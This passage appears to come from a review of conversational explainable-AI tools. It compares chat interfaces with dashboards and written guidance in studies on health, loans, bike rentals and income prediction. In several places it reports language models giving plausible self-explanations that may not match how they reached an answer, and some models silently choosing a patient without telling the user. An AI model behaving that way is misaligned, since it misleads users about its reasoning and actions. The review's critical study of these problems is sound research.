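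It does much less to tell users how accurate an explanation is, which 24 of the 26 interviewees wanted. The software calculates a faithfulness score to choose an explanation, but the replies in the sample conversation don't include it. The reply about BMI includes a 95% confidence interval, from 2.685 to 3.035, but this shows only how precisely the software has estimated BMI's average rank among patients over 30. The interval could be just as narrow if all the rankings were wrong about what the model relies on.

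Slack and colleagues list warnings about inaccurate explanations among the system's safeguards, but the sample replies about feature importance contain no such warning. When the imaginary system in the interview paper explained the lung cancer predictions, it added that it was highly confident because the explanations had "high fidelity".

Adding the faithfulness score to each reply would be easy, but few users could interpret it. An explanation could score 0.13, the best of the five, and still be poor. Telling the user whether the five explanations agreed about BMI would be more useful. The software has already computed all five, and a disagreement would at least give a doctor a reason to be careful.

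### Versions for language models

TalkToModel cannot explain models that take free text as input, such as hate speech detectors. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and their colleagues have worked on this problem. In June 2022 Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller, in *Mediators*, drew on the interviews and the modular design to sketch a conversational system for text models. They wanted it to track what the user already knew, so that it could give short explanations and let the user ask for more. They also warned that explanations in ordinary language can be convincing without being faithful to the model, which can lead users to trust them when they shouldn't.

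*InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted TalkToModel to explain models that process text. It can ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous or incomplete, which addresses one of the difficulties foreseen in 2022. But it used a single attribution method instead of searching for the most faithful one, as TalkToModel did. It also added free-text rationales, short written justifications of a prediction. A separate language model writes these, so they may have little to do with how the original model reached its answer. Ten students who tried the system nevertheless gave the rationales the highest average ratings of any type of explanation.

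In a second test, people tried to guess the model's prediction after reading one or more explanations. They guessed correctly about 95% of the time after seeing a rationale and 91% after seeing word-level attributions. But only six people took part, and four were authors of the paper. A rationale can also reveal the prediction it justifies, so a correct guess doesn't prove that the reader understood the model.

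*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) uses one language model to interpret the user's questions, perform the task, explain its own answers and handle the replies. To interpret a question, the model first picks the type of operation and then fills in the details. The largest model tested with this method translated 88.24% of 119 test questions correctly. Users can enter their own text and ask for attributions as well as the model's written account of its answer. Wang and colleagues consider such self-explanation crucial for faithfulness, but a model can write a plausible account that doesn't match how it reached its answer. They left user studies to future work.

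## Experiments comparing conversation with dashboards and written guidance

In the TalkToModel experiment, people found facts about a model faster and more accurately by chatting than by using a dashboard, but they had no decisions to make. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people each judged ten loan applications, with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time.

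### Loan decisions with imperfect advice

Each participant first read an applicant's details, such as income and credit history, and judged whether the applicant was creditworthy. The participant then saw the model's advice and could change their answer. One group saw only the advice. A second group could also use a dashboard with SHAP scores, counterfactual explanations and a tool for trying out changes to the application.

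Three more groups got the same kinds of explanation through a chat window. In the basic version, users clicked buttons to choose their questions. The second version also steered them towards the features behind their own first answer. In the third, users typed their questions, and a GPT-4 agent picked an explanation and wrote the reply.

The most informative cases are those where the person and the model disagreed. There were only two possible answers, so one of them had to be right. Relative self-reliance measures how often people kept a correct first answer when the model disagreed. A low score suggests over-reliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong. A second measure shows how often people switched from a wrong first answer to the model's correct one.

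| Group | Kept a correct first answer | Switched to correct advice | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.57 | 0.35 | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 0.29 | 0.50 | 65% | 34 min |
| Chat with buttons | 0.23 | 0.60 | 67% | 52 min |
| Chat steered to the user's reasons | 0.26 | 0.52 | 64% | 45 min |
| Chat with GPT-4 agent | 0.11 | 0.48 | 63% | 62 min |

All four groups with explanations gave up significantly more of their correct answers than the group without them, and the difference was large. The GPT-4 group also did significantly worse than the dashboard group, but the groups using the two button-based chats did not. The experiment therefore doesn't show that conversation in itself causes more over-reliance than a dashboard.

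Accuracy barely changed, because people with explanations abandoned more of both their wrong and their right answers. Someone who always followed the advice would have scored 70%, better than any group's average, so heavy reliance was not a bad policy for this task. But explanations are supposed to help people tell good advice from bad, and the GPT-4 group accepted correct advice about as often as the dashboard group while abandoning far more of their own correct answers.

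There are three reasons to be cautious about the figure of 0.11. The model gave wrong advice on only three of the ten applications, so one person's score could depend on a single decision. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up that was not in their preregistered plan. Participants in that group spent almost three times as long on the study as the advice-only group, so some may have accepted the advice because they were tired.

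### Understanding and trust in the loan experiment

He and colleagues report in their abstract that the conversational interface can bring "a better understanding of the AI system among users and higher user trust" than the dashboard, but their hypothesis tests give this claim much less support. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the button-based chats, and the researchers conclude in the results section that their hypothesis about understanding was not supported.

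They also compared the three features that users named as most important with SHAP's ranking. The GPT-4 group's answers matched the ranking significantly less well than those of every other group that received explanations. This test is imperfect, because users seem to have named the features that mattered to their own decision. Someone could know that the model relied on income and still decide on other grounds. But people who follow a model's advice as often as the GPT-4 group did would usually be expected to name more of the features it relied on.

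He and colleagues measured trust on three scales, and the groups differed significantly only on the one that measured how understandable and predictable the system seemed. There, the dashboard group and the two button-based chat groups scored higher than the advice-only group, but the chat groups did not score significantly higher than the dashboard group. The researchers call this partial support for their hypothesis about trust, citing a marginal difference in favour of the chats.

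The GPT-4 group reported slightly less trust than the other groups with explanations, although this difference was not significant either. But people in this group gave up their own correct answers most often, a problem that a developer relying on trust questionnaires would have missed.

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have seen an explanation believe they understand a system better than they do. Participants who reported more understanding and trust also tended to over-rely more, which fits this idea, but the experiment did not measure the illusion directly. A simpler possibility is that people find the reasons given for a wrong prediction persuasive without feeling that they understand the model any better.

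### Correcting a flawed model

People could also use explanations to work out where a model goes wrong. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues tested this with 42 people whose jobs involved making decisions. The task was to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day.

The researchers deliberately trained the prediction model on too little data, so it learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind. All participants could see plots of how each feature contributed to a prediction. Half could also question an assistant built on an OpenAI language model, while the other half had a fixed set of written questions and answers about how to read the plots.

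Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the true number of rentals after each one. They then made new predictions without assistance and answered questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong. The bonus depended on these new predictions, so participants had a reason to pay attention during practice.

| Measure | Conversational assistant | Written answers |
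|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error (rentals) | 100.73 | 97.87 |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Questions about its errors answered correctly | 0.34 | 0.31 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Both groups had a lower average error than the model's 120.56, but the study had no group without assistance. The improvement may have come from the plots, the feedback or common sense about cycling in the wind.

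Kruschel and colleagues had expected the assistant to do better on all three measures, and offer three possible reasons why it didn't. People made only modest use of the help available, so many may hardly have had a conversation. The task may have been too easy to raise many questions. And the type of model used shows exactly how each feature contributes, so the plots may have been enough. A fourth reason is that the written answers were good. The researchers based them on common questions from an earlier test, and a well-written page can answer most questions when they are that predictable.

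The study rules out a dramatic benefit from conversation in this task, but a smaller benefit that is still useful remains possible. From the reported figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in prediction error runs from about 10 rentals in the assistant's favour to about 15 against it. An advantage of 10 would be nearly half of the participants' whole improvement over the model. Since the differences were so small, the authors also doubt that a much larger sample would change the result, but the interval is too wide to justify that confidence.

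### The same explanations in two interfaces

Barbu and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the interface. Their chat tool, the Explainability Assistant, and their dashboard offered the same model of heart disease and explanation methods: SHAP, counterfactual explanations and a way to try out changes to a patient's data.

The Explainability Assistant works much like TalkToModel, but it uses a general-purpose language model instead of the specially trained T5. The language model reads the question, chooses from 20 functions and writes a short note about what it is going to do. The software then runs the functions and puts the results into fixed templates. The language model never receives the results, so it cannot misreport them, and the patients' records do not go to the company that runs the model.

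The language model can still choose the wrong function. Barbu and colleagues tested six models on 343 conversational turns, and the best handled 89.8% correctly. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which they used with participants, handled 86.9% correctly, but it got only 2 of 15 right when the request conflicted with something earlier in the conversation. Some of the other models had a more worrying fault. If the user didn't say which patient they meant, these models picked patient 0 or 1 without telling the user.

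Ten people took part in the user study, and the researchers excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other misconduct. The remaining five, all with healthcare backgrounds, used both tools. They typically rated the chat two points higher on a five-point scale for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding. Their typical ratings for trust and likely future use were the same for both tools. The participant with the most clinical experience saw no difference between the two on any of these points.

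Accuracy differed most clearly on a question about which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the chat, four of the five participants correctly answered resting blood pressure. With the dashboard, the question was about a different patient, and all five instead named the feature that mattered most to the model overall. The dashboard shows the patient's ranking and the overall ranking side by side, and two participants said they couldn't tell which one the question referred to.

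This was also where people had the most trouble with the dashboard in the TalkToModel study, which apparently used the same open-source product. Conversation therefore appears to have had the same advantage in both studies, probably because people who ask about one patient get an answer about that patient. Clearer labels on the dashboard might remove much of this advantage, though neither study tested that.

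The three participants who asked for a combined tool had different designs in mind. One would add a chat panel to the dashboard, and another would put parts of the dashboard into the chat. The third was open to either, but thought a dashboard looked more professional in a clinic because it showed that its user had expertise.

### Evidence in favour of conversation

Healthcare workers who used a tool combining a dashboard with a chat were enthusiastic about the chat. In *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) built a diabetes dashboard with a chat panel based on TalkToModel. TalkToModel's own language model handles the questions it supports, and Claude Haiku, a general-purpose language model, answers the rest. Their first prototype was mainly a chat, but after showing it to two nurses, they switched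 to a dashboard with a chat beside it.

Of the 30 healthcare professionals who tried the finished version, 29 said that the chat helped them understand the explanations. Eight mentioned the chart that compared the range of values behind the model's predictions with the range in medical guidelines. One participant had not understood the difference between the two ranges until the chatbot explained it.

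The study is much weaker evidence that people learned more from the chat than they would have from an alternative. It had no comparison group, and Samimi and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of their understanding. Average ratings of understanding were higher for the final chat task than for the first task (4.05 against 3.77), but by then people had also had more practice. The researchers told participants to use the chat and excluded those who asked far fewer questions than the rest, which probably removed some of the people who found the chat least useful.

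An earlier experiment provides stronger evidence of learning. For *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024), Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues recruited 200 people in 2023 and asked them to predict whether a model would place someone's income above or below $50,000. Participants made their predictions, studied the model's explanations and then predicted the same cases again. One group got the explanations by clicking on questions in a chat window, while the other read them all in a report.

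The two groups were similarly good at predicting the model's answers at first, but the chat group was significantly better afterwards (*p* = 0.004). Its members did not feel they understood the model any better than the other group did, so the benefit did not show up in self-reports, just as the harm in the loan experiment did not show up in trust ratings. The people in the chat group who improved most typically asked which features mattered most and then explored what would happen if one of them changed.

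Mindlin and colleagues analysed only 107 of the 200 participants. They made the usual exclusions for rushing or failing attention checks, but they also excluded people who justified their final answers with a decoy feature that had no effect on the model. Participants gave those answers after the explanations, so this rule may have removed some of those who had learned least. The two groups were almost equal in size after the exclusions, so there is no obvious sign that the rule favoured the chat.

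### Why the results differ

These results are compatible with TalkToModel's, because the experiments asked people to do different things with different alternatives to conversation.

| Task | Alternative to conversation | Result for conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Find facts about a diabetes model (TalkToModel) | Dashboard | Faster and more accurate |
| Find facts about a heart disease model | Dashboard | Better on one patient-level question, with five people |
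| Predict an income model's answers | Written report | More accurate |
| Correct a bike-rental model | Written answers | No clear difference |
| Decide on loans with a model's advice | Dashboard | Similar with buttons, more over-reliance with GPT-4 |

The most important difference is whether the tool contained the answer. TalkToModel could look up the facts its users needed, but no explanation in the loan experiment could show whether the model was right about an applicant. People had to weigh the model's reasons against their own, and seeing them sooner doesn't necessarily help with that.

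The alternatives to chat also varied in how much choice they gave people. Mindlin et al. compared a chat to a report that presented everything at once. He et al. compared a very similar chat, also with preset questions, to a dashboard where people could already choose what to look at, and found that the chat did not significantly improve understanding. Choosing which questions to ask may therefore matter more than having a conversation, though the studies also differed in other ways.

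The systems also produce their replies differently. TalkToModel and the Explainability Assistant fill in templates, while the GPT-4 agent in the loan experiment wrote its own text around the explanations. The GPT-4 agent was the only conversational version that led to significantly more over-reliance than the dashboard. Its fluent writing may have caused this, but it also let people type any question, so the experiment cannot separate the two possible causes. A direct test would give two groups the same typed chat and vary only how the replies are written.

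The participants also differed, ranging from nurses to members of the public. As in the TalkToModel study, few resembled the practitioners interviewed in 2022. Those practitioners might be better at rejecting bad advice than someone judging loans for the first time.

### When the colleague is a language model

The interviewees wanted to treat a model as a colleague, but users can mistake which model they are talking to. When Barbu and colleagues asked participants to describe the model that predicted heart disease, one participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which only ran the chat, while a small decision tree made the predictions. Someone who confuses the two may judge the predictions by how well the chatbot writes. Using one language model to both make and explain the decision avoids this confusion, but its reasons become harder to check. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*,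 Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor asking such a chatbot what would happen if a single blood test came back normal. The chatbot replies that this depends on the overall picture, whereas a simple points score would give the doctor a definite answer.

Research on whether language models' stated reasons match what drives their answers has produced mixed results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations from every model tested helped other models predict its behaviour, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested small open models that often said they rejected an option because its description lacked some fact, such as a date of death. Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again. In one set of tests, this changed the models' choices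 significantly more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the effect was not significant with other models or with more options. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the "missing" fact was already in the description. Users can catch this error by rereading the description, but they can't tell that way whether a true reason influenced the answer.
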